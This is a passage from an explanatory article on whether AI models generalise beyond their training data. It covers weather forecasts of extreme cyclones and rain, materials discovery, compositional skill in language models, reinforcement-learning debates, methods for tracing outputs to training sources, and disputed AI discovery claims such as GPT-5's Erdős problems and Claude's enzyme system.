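Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm. Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model without them in the western Pacific and another without them in the North Atlantic. Each version forecast that every test cyclone in the ocean with the missing storms would intensify, and many forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. The Pacific version matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 cyclones there. The Pacific test was harder because the western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the cyclones removed in the global experiment, compared with about 9% for the North Atlantic.

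The comparison shows that the network can apply what it learned about strong storms in one place to another, even though it receives information about location. However, storms outside the tropics didn't help it with tropical cyclones, although they reached similarly low pressures in all the training sets. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on the heat released when moisture condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

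### Rain over Dubai

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in twelve hours to the area around Dubai, according to the standard reconstruction of past weather. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

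Sun and colleagues consider two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on data in which such storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in twelve hours. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, though it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

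This is good evidence that GraphCast transfers what it learns between regions, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The altered data not only left out the heavy rain but also falsely showed that even the most powerful of these storms produce only 30 mm. A model that could extrapolate well might also have learned this false pattern and applied it to Dubai. The cyclone experiment does not have this problem, because it removed the strong storms and left the rest of the data unchanged.

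Sun and colleagues suggest that translocation may be interpolation inside the network, if similar storms from different regions have similar internal representations. They describe this as speculation. If they are right, translocation would be like the point on the circle, which is outside the hull in one description and inside it in another.

### Do the newer models do better?

FourCastNet is an early model, and researchers disagree about how well its successors forecast extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model, consistently forecast record-breaking weather better than leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI models underestimate record-breaking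 events by an amount roughly proportional to the margin by which they break the previous record.

*Beyond the record* (2026) replies that this growth should be expected even from a model that can extrapolate. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in temperature five days ahead is predictable, the rest is chance, and a forecaster predicts everything that can be predicted. If temperatures follow a bell curve, forecasts for days that turn out 12 degrees warmer than normal will average 9 degrees above normal, and forecasts for days that turn out 16 degrees warmer will average 12. The shortfall grows from 3 degrees to 4 because the hottest days are hot partly by chance, and choosing them afterwards selects for days when chance added warmth.

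This selection effect also applies to physics-based forecasts, so it cannot by itself explain why HRES did better. *Beyond the record* also cites a comparison in which the AI forecasts often contained more information about extreme outcomes than HRES did, once all the forecasts had been corrected with the same statistical method. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also reports that newer AI models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, do better than physics-based models on record-breaking heat.

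For cyclones, accuracy depends on the quantity being forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, Google DeepMind's FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble did to the places where the storm went. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak, and the spread of its forecasts did not correctly represent the uncertainty.

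The weak winds come at least partly from the training data. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most of these models train, underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a related model on weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model forecast wind strength more accurately than HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model. However, both cyclone studies kept strong storms in the training data, so their results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure when such storms were missing.

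### Crystals that may or may not be new

Materials scientists often test a model by withholding a whole category of materials from its training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) withheld all the materials that contained a given element, contained elements from a given row or column of the periodic table, or had a given type of crystal structure. Models then predicted properties of the withheld materials, such as their energy.

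Many of these tests were easier than their labels suggest. Li and colleagues examined how the materials were distributed in the models' representations and found that most of the withheld ones lay in regions that the training data covered well. The models did badly mainly on materials outside those regions.

How a model's inputs describe an element helps explain this. Suppose a model has never encountered cobalt. If each element has its own separate input, cobalt is like a word missing from a language model's training text. If the inputs are properties such as atomic size, cobalt lies close to iron and nickel, and the training set may include similar compounds of those metals, so the model may still have the information it needs.

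The same question arose in 2023, when Google researchers presented GNoME, a system that combined machine learning with physical calculations of stability to propose hundreds of thousands of new stable crystals. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), critiqued the work in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. They distinguished new compositions within known types of structure from completely new structures, and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

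A calculation assigns every atom a fixed place, but in a real crystal two similar metals may occupy each other's places at random. A supposedly new compound can then turn out to be a disordered form of a known one. Somebody has to make the material and examine it to find out, because a calculated energy does not show this.

Researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported that it made 41 new compounds in its first 17 days of operation in 2023. According to Helix (2026), other chemists objected that some of them were already known, and the A-Lab researchers defended their use of the word "novelty". Proposed materials that closely resemble known crystals are more likely to exist but less likely to be new. A high success rate in making predicted materials is therefore weak evidence of accuracy far from the training data unless someone also measures how much the materials differ from known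 ones.

### Slopes, breaks and missing warnings

The decline for proteins looks smooth because it averages many complexes. For a single complex, the 25 poses were usually all correct or all incorrect. Complete failures become more common as complexes get further from the training data, so users cannot assume that a slightly unfamiliar complex will reduce accuracy only a little.

The cyclone forecasts failed close to the edge of the training range. They predicted pressures about 8 hectopascals beyond it, while the real storms went at least 18 beyond it. Sun and colleagues tried only one cutoff, so nobody knows whether a model trained on Category 3 storms could have predicted Category 5 storms.

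In all three fields, models could often handle a new case if the training data included its difficult part in another setting. The data contained cofactors in other pockets, strong cyclones in other oceans, and close relatives of a missing element. Counting a case as unfamiliar because its label or location is new can therefore overstate how well a model extrapolates.

The warning signs were less consistent. Agreement between predictions was the best available signal for proteins, but it would have been badly misleading for Hurricane Lee. All 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones were wrong in the same direction, including those from networks trained separately. Networks that lack the same data can make the same mistake, which comparing them does not reveal.

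Physical plausibility was also a poor warning sign of errors far from the training data. Of the otherwise correct poses, 67% passed a set of physical checks at low similarity to the training data and 72% at high similarity, a difference within the reported uncertainty. Near the centres of cyclones, FourCastNet's winds and pressures violated a basic physical balance even when it had trained on all the data, and the version trained without strong cyclones was not noticeably worse.

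A forecaster could instead check whether the starting conditions lie within the training range. This check would have flagged the forecasts that began when the cyclones were already below 988 hectopascals. But it would have missed the forecasts that Sun and colleagues started a day before the storms reached that pressure, because the starting pressures were within the training range and the storms left it only later.

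## Can models combine known skills in ways they were never shown?

The cofactors in unfamiliar pockets and the strong cyclones in other oceans were new cases with familiar parts. This suggests that models might recombine what they know, as well as fill in between examples or go beyond them. Anyone who understands "red car", "blue car" and "red boat" also understands "blue boat". Researchers call success on such cases compositional generalisation.

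Language models need this ability because combinations vastly outnumber examples. The number of ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000 is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains at most 50 billion sentences. If each sentence showed a different set of five skills, the collection would cover about 0.6% of all possible sets of five.

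### A test made of random combinations

Yu and colleagues built a test on this reasoning. It picks k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or red herring (an irrelevant distraction), and one of 100 topics, such as sewing or duelling. The model has to write a sensible passage on the topic that illustrates all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Every skill has an entry or listing on Wikipedia, so it will have appeared in any language model's training data. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they needed more than seven minutes per question.

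GPT-4, the strongest model tested, earned full marks on 94% of sets of two skills, 52% of sets of four and 29% of sets of six. GPT-3.5 fell from 53% with two skills to 8% with four. These figures count the best of three attempts. GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own, but in a small trial human graders disagreed more with one another than their average did with GPT-4.

To find out whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers, Yu and colleagues estimated how many passages in the training text show a given set of k skills on a given topic. If skills and topics occur independently, the average number is

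pₛᵏ · pₜ · L,

where pₛ is the average frequency of a skill (at most 0.0144 once the 17 commonest are removed), pₜ is that of a topic (at most 0.0022), and L is the number of sentences. For six skills this comes to about 0.001, so at most one combination in a thousand occurs in the text. GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of such combinations in a stricter version of the test, and nearly all of those must have been new to it. For five skills the estimate is 0.07 and GPT-4's success rate was 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes were new.

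The independence assumption is the weak point, since Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills, and a writer who uses one rhetorical device may well use several. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 on far more text than RedPajama contains. Their conclusion that over a third of the successes were new combinations would still hold if the estimate for six skills were off by a factor of fifty, but it would not hold for five skills if that estimate were off by 20%. The 8% also probably represents only two or three successes, because only about 32 of 100 random sets of six would contain none of the common skills. Searching the training documents for matches would be more direct, but few companies release them.

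The skills in this test can also be used independently of each other. A passage can open with a metaphor and close with an unrelated red herring, whereas each step in a proof or computer program has to use the results of earlier steps.

### When are the parts enough?

Suppose a model has learned two functions, f and g, and has to compute g(f(x)). It must recognise that the task calls for f and then g. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that recognising the composition and matching each skill to its step is crucial. The model must also carry f(x) over correctly, and g must work on the values that f produces. Those values can fall outside the range on which the model learned g, even when both skills are familiar. For example, a model may have learned to write a string twice and to reverse strings of up to ten letters. If it doubles an eight-letter string and then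 reverses the result, it has to reverse sixteen letters.

Even when all these conditions hold, errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. If each step is 95% reliable, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time, and fifty about 8% of the time. To complete a hundred steps 90% of the time, a model must be about 99.9% reliable at each one.

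Real errors are rarely independent. The whole task succeeds 95% of the time if the ten steps always fail on the same problems, but only 50% of the time if no two steps ever fail on the same problem. A model may also notice and fix a mistake, although checking can do harm. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, on math problems of graded difficulty. In about 38% of its wrong answers at the easiest level, the model had first reached the correct answer and then replaced it.

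Arithmetic slips also don't explain all failures on long problems. In one family of problems, the model must find the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another and can be found by a routine calculation. In its wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1 devoted about 65% of its reasoning to calculation for the smallest matrices and less than 40% for the largest. It spent more of its reasoning on the largest matrices guessing the answer, though the calculations it did do were more often correct than on small matrices.

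### Training on parts, testing on wholes

OMEGA also tests what a model learns from controlled training, using three kinds of generalisation adapted from Boden's work on creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Compositional problems require the model to combine two skills it was trained on separately. Transformative problems require a different idea because the trained method becomes too laborious. For example, a model trained to count words by listing cases must count the words of length n from a three-letter alphabet in which no letter appears more than n − 1 times. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout.

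Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels the model had practised and by 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Practising skills separately helped much less on problems that combined them. Accuracy on rotating polygons alone rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on combined problems improved little or not at all. On most transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero. Training lowered accuracy on unusual matrix-rank problems from 70% to 40%.

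One of their examples raises a doubt about whether the model had all the parts. It practises finding common divisors of whole numbers and real roots of polynomials, and the test asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The first polynomial's only real root is 1, and the second's are 2 and −2, so a model that combined its two skills in the obvious way would conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. To find the answer, the model needs another idea, such as dividing one polynomial by the other.

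Artificial tasks can avoid this problem. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing its vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16 and taught them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time. They then hid the definitions, trained copies of the model further in different ways on some of the functions, and tested them on combinations of the others. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning on single functions, scored about 90% on single functions. If its only difficulty with combinations were compounding errors, it should have scored about 81% on combinations of two and 73% on combinations of three.

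| | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from 90% accuracy on single functions | 81% | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| After fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions could apply them but not combine them. More than half the time, it ignored the combination and dealt with only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were in applying single functions. Accuracy with four functions rose from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised more than two. Accuracy still fell faster as functions were added than it would if errors were independent. In that case, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on three. Part of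 the reason may be that several of the functions lengthen strings, and the model learned them on strings of three to ten letters.

The practice also helped with a different task, Countdown, where the goal is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had practised combining string functions but had not learned the basic Countdown skill failed completely. Combining thus seems to be a separate skill, but one that helps only when the model already has the basic skills the task requires.

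Yuan and colleagues think the model did poorly on OMEGA's combined problems because its training never rewarded it for combining skills. Their own model trained on single functions failed in the same way.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern with standard programming tasks, such as inserting items into a list and deleting them. Practising single operations did little to improve three small models from different developers on sequences of operations, whereas practising sequences generally helped with both. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. The models were nearly perfect at the single operations in these tasks, but the scores of those trained only on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on the whole task as it grew.

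Practice in combining skills also helps larger models with more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After this training, accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 46% to 74% for a model with 8 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

The shape of a combination can matter as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted a model's Countdown solutions by structure. A solution like (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while a − (b × (c + d)) leans to the right, with each operation needing the result of everything after it. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to succeed with structures absent from training, but the model learned balanced ones earlier and remained unreliable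 on those that lean right. This may be because it writes from left to right and must choose the outer operation before working out the inner one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account. Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before answering. The paper's experiments trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changed the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. Performance broke down outside the training distribution, where the paper calls this reasoning "a brittle mirage". The string experiment is evidence against the broadest version of this claim, because its model solved longer combinations than it had practised, using functions left out of that practice. But its accuracy dropped steeply with every added function, so the two results differ less than their titles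 suggest. Models trained from scratch on a narrow task also have no other skills to draw on, whereas Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

### Where the first success comes from

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Yuan and colleagues had their model make 16 attempts at each problem and discarded problems on which all the attempts failed or all succeeded. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, 56% of problems will have at least one correct attempt among the 16. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of problems will, and at zero none will, so the model will have no correct attempts to learn from.

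This may resolve part of a disagreement with *Select and Improve* (2026). Its task was a chain of algebra problems, each needing the previous one's answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it achieved nothing, even though the model could solve the problems separately. The string experiment needed no worked examples of combinations, but its reinforcement learning started with pairs, which the model could already solve given enough attempts.

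Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning never adds depth. In their task, a model sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and has to write a program that performs it, using 119 basic operations. Many two-step programs can be replaced by a single operation. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by half a turn. A model with 8 billion weights learned almost nothing about combining operations from worked examples with such shortcuts, solving 0.6% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts. With examples that had no shortcut, it solved 18.3%, and in a series with up to 250 such examples the figure rose to 33.6%.

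After training on single-step examples alone, reinforcement learning produced no combinations. After training on two-step examples, it helped slightly with two-step tasks, but results on three- and four-step tasks stayed about the same. Adding 250 worked three-step examples raised success on three-step tasks from 1.0% to 9.2%. Ma and Anand have so far presented these results only on a workshop poster and have not released the paper or the code.

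Their finding about depth conflicts with the rise from 1% to 15% on four string functions, but the two tasks make different demands. A string problem names the functions and gives their order, so the model only has to apply them. In the grid task, the model has to work out which operations to use and in what order, and 119 operations allow up to 14,161 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples. A model may learn to carry out longer sequences without getting better at finding them.

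### What does "already able" mean?

In the dispute over reinforcement learning, both sides use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is about 1% for ten attempts, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. To estimate pass@k, researchers have the model attempt the problem n times and count the c correct attempts. They then calculate the probability that a random selection of k of those attempts includes at least one correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

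*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely, adds no new ones and loses some. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems that it had not practised.

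| | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Such a reversal can happen because pass@k rewards variety. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second is far ahead with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the first solves about 99% of the problems and the second still solves 70%.

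The loss is less general than the summary implies, and it appears clearly only after longer training. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the original on MATH500, even with 256 attempts, and so were models trained with five other versions of reinforcement learning. The evidence that training added little is stronger. Given enough attempts, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the original had not.

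Some of these solutions could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed blindly a thousand times would have a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. Of six hard problems on which they could reach a verdict, the original model had at least one valid solution to five. Deciding whether a solution is valid still requires judgement. One solution that they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then adds 437 and 468 and is again 100 too low. The errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so the resulting equation and the final answer, 73, are both right.

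Yuan and colleagues reply that models have little to learn from reinforcement learning on problems that the original model can already solve with enough attempts. In their string problems, the advantage of training also shrank with more attempts on easy problems, but it grew on hard ones. On problems with five functions, the model trained partly on pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. ProRL, also cited in Abdulsalam's (2026) summary of the debate, presents evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning leads to behaviours that the original model does not produce even in extensive sampling. In Ma and Anand's grid task, however, the advantage disappeared from 256 attempts onwards.

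More experiments of this kind cannot settle the question unless researchers agree on how many attempts to allow. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but rely on their original models having succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is an affordable number. However, a limit based on affordability depends as much on the price of computing as on the model, so a number of attempts that is too expensive one year may be affordable the next.

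Compounding makes the line even harder to draw. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in ten billion attempts on average, so even a thousand attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. This result fits Yue and colleagues' description, because training only made already available steps more likely, but it fits Yuan and colleagues' equally well, because the model now regularly does something that nobody would ever have seen it do before.

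The number of attempts a model needs also matters in practice. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useful to someone with an automatic checker, who can let it run and keep the attempt that passes. Without a checker, that person has a thousand answers and no way to tell which one is right.

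## Can a new output be traced back to training material?

Yu and colleagues could not search GPT-4's training text, so they had to estimate how many of its skill combinations were new. Researchers who have a model's training material can look for the sources of an output directly. Their findings depend on what they count as a source: the same words, the same idea in other words, or a method that the model applied to something else.

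### Matching words

The simplest search takes every run of n consecutive words in a model's output, called an n-gram, and looks it up in the training text. The share of n-grams not found there is the output's n-novelty. For long runs, this share is high for almost any writer because the possible word sequences far outnumber those in any training text. This percentage therefore means little without the same figure for human text.

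Such comparisons have given opposite results. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), 2% to 3% of the word pairs produced by models trained on Wikipedia articles were new, compared with 6% in human-written text held back for testing. For triples, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. For runs of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models, and found the reverse. Pythia's text was more novel than human writing for runs of up to four words and less novel for longer ones. Larger models repeated more, as did models set to stay closer to their most likely next words. Because the two studies used different models, they don't establish whether models in general copy more than people do.

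Searching for matching words also misses paraphrases. "The sum of two even numbers is even" and "adding one even number to another always gives an even result" have no two consecutive words in common. If the training text contained only the first sentence, a search would count every word pair in the second as new. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that reworded test questions in the training text can affect a model's score even though n-gram searches don't detect them. A match doesn't prove copying, either. "The answer is 21" surely occurs in any large training text, but a model that writes it may have done the sum.

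### Removing a document on paper

A different approach is to ask how the output would change if a particular document had not been in the training set. The exact way to find out is to remove the document, train the model again and compare. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

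I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) for its error on document x, and f for the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, which describes how steeply that error rises when the weights move. The formula calculates how the document shifts the weights, given how tightly the rest of the training data constrain them, and whether that shift makes the answer more or less probable. It multiplies rates of change at two inputs, like the similarity measure in Domingos' sum over training examples.

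A model with one parameter, θ, shows how the estimate works. Suppose training sets θ to 4, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)². H is then 1, and the influence of the example 10 on θ is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing that example lowers its weight in the average from 1/4 to 0, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is actually 2. The predicted change has the right direction but is too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, such as removing one document from millions.

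For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it, partly by treating the network's layers as independent. As a check, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

The researchers then studied two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical questions involving two-step sums, the slope of a line or linear equations. The researchers ranked 5 million passages of training text by their influence on each answer.

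For factual questions, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions they almost never did, even when the answer occurred elsewhere in the 5 million passages. Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Many of the highest-ranked passages showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in computer code. Each factual question depended on mostly separate passages. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answer the mathematical questions by applying procedures learned from documents rather than by retrieving answers.

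They also found that single documents mattered less for reasoning than for facts, but that result is harder to interpret. If a thousand documents explain how to calculate a slope, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if the model copied the explanation word for word. Influence scores measure the effect of one document at a time, so they understate the influence of sources with many duplicates. The low ranking of the answers is better evidence, because those answers were in the data.

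*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) approaches the same question by changing the training. Language models trained first on abstract procedural data then learned more from language, code and mathematics than models without that first stage. This fits the idea that procedures can be separated from the content they usually appear in.

Influence estimation cannot yet trace a new theorem. Ruis and colleagues chose school-level tasks on which the models were at least 80% correct. Ranking the whole training text for a single question would take about as much computing as the original training, so they used a sample, which may omit a decisive document. The method also needs the model's weights and training data, which people outside the leading companies don't have.

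### Pictures made of patches

For one kind of image generator, theory goes further and predicts the new picture from the training pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. During training, it receives images with noise added and learns to estimate the clean ones. With a finite training set, the best possible estimate for a noisy image y has a simple formula,

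x̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where the xᵢ are the training images, the weights wᵢ sum to one, and σ is the amount of noise. This estimate is a weighted average of training images, so it lies inside their convex hull. As σ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training image. A model that learned its task perfectly could therefore produce only copies.

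Real diffusion models produce original images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute this to two limits of convolutional networks. The networks estimate each pixel from only the patch around it, and they treat patches the same way wherever they are in the image. The theory therefore applies the ideal estimate to patches instead of whole images. Different parts of a new image can then match different training images, and a patch from a training image can appear in a new position.

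Suppose the training set consists of two rows of pixels, one all black and one all white. The ideal estimate can only reproduce one of these rows. If the model uses patches three pixels wide, each pixel only has to match the majority of its own patch, so the model can produce any row in which every run of one colour is at least two pixels long. With eight pixels there are 26 such rows, 24 of them new. With twenty pixels there are 8,362. The number of possible new images grows exponentially with size, even though every small patch in them follows the training data.

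Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's predictions with the outputs of trained networks on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces. After they calibrated one setting that changes over the denoising steps, the predictions typically accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in an output. This is much stronger evidence of recombination than noticing afterwards that a generated face has familiar eyes, because the theory specifies which parts are combined and how, and its predictions could have been wrong.

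The close match applies to networks built only from convolutions. Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another, so the assumption that each pixel depends only on its surroundings fails. The theory also does not apply to proofs, where the last line may depend on a definition in the first.

### Specialists looking for the original

People can recognise an idea in different words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 specialists in language processing to read 50 research documents written by AI systems and search for earlier work that each one resembled. The sample consisted of 36 new proposals, generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the specialists knew well, and 14 documents that two earlier projects had showcased. The specialists scored each document from 1 to 5.

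| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds point by point to one or two earlier papers | 9 |
| 4 | A large part of the method combines two or three earlier works | 9 |
| 3 | The method resembles existing ones, but no small set of papers matches it | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They wrote to the suspected sources' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 18 cases, or 24% of all the documents. The other six, which would bring the total to 36%, are unconfirmed because they could not reach the authors. Word matching would be little help here. The proposal generator has a built-in AI-based check that compares each proposal with papers it finds online, but that check had passed every document with a score of 5.

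The researchers regard their rates as a lower bound because the specialists had limited time. Other features of the study could have raised the rates. The specialists were told to presume plagiarism, and the published counts imply that source authors lowered another six accusations to a score of 3 or 2. All 50 documents came from AI systems, so the study has no rate for human proposals to compare with. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, reviewers who had no reason to suspect plagiarism rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. That result probably reflects how hard it is to judge novelty without a search more than how novel the proposals were.

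It is also unclear whether the borrowed ideas came from training. The generator first retrieved published papers on the topic and gave them to the model, and these may have included some of the originals. The study traces ideas to the literature, which is what matters for giving credit, but it does not establish that the model learned them in training.

The scoring scale also shows a limit of this method. A specialist can identify one source, or a mixture of two or three. But a proposal that draws a little from each of fifty papers gets a 3 at most, and nobody can tell whether it adds anything beyond what those papers contain.

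### Ten problems that were not unsolved

In October 2025, a claim about GPT-5 showed how easily people can think a model has solved a problem when it has only found an existing solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems that fellow mathematician Paul Erdős left. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the story began with a modest post about GPT-5 dealing with problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, also a mathematician, then wrote that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, turned this into a claim that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

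Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Tracing was trivial in this case because the output was a list of references. The mistake was to use one person's list as a record of what is known in mathematics. Finding the papers was still useful, since the list's maintainer had missed them. The episode has no bearing on later solutions, such as the geometry counterexample of May 2026, except as a reason to search the literature thoroughly before calling a problem unsolved.

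### An enzyme system and a dissertation

A harder case, in which the possible source was unpublished, arose in biology a year later. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had discovered a system named ART "with only high-level direction from our scientists". ART, whose function is still unknown, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

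Part of what Claude found in viral DNA was already public. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 paper on one such virus had identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA associated with it, but had not described the repeats or the partner gene. The claimed novelty is therefore how these elements are arranged. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching public databases, picked out some 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One copy noticed the repeats while reading the DNA.

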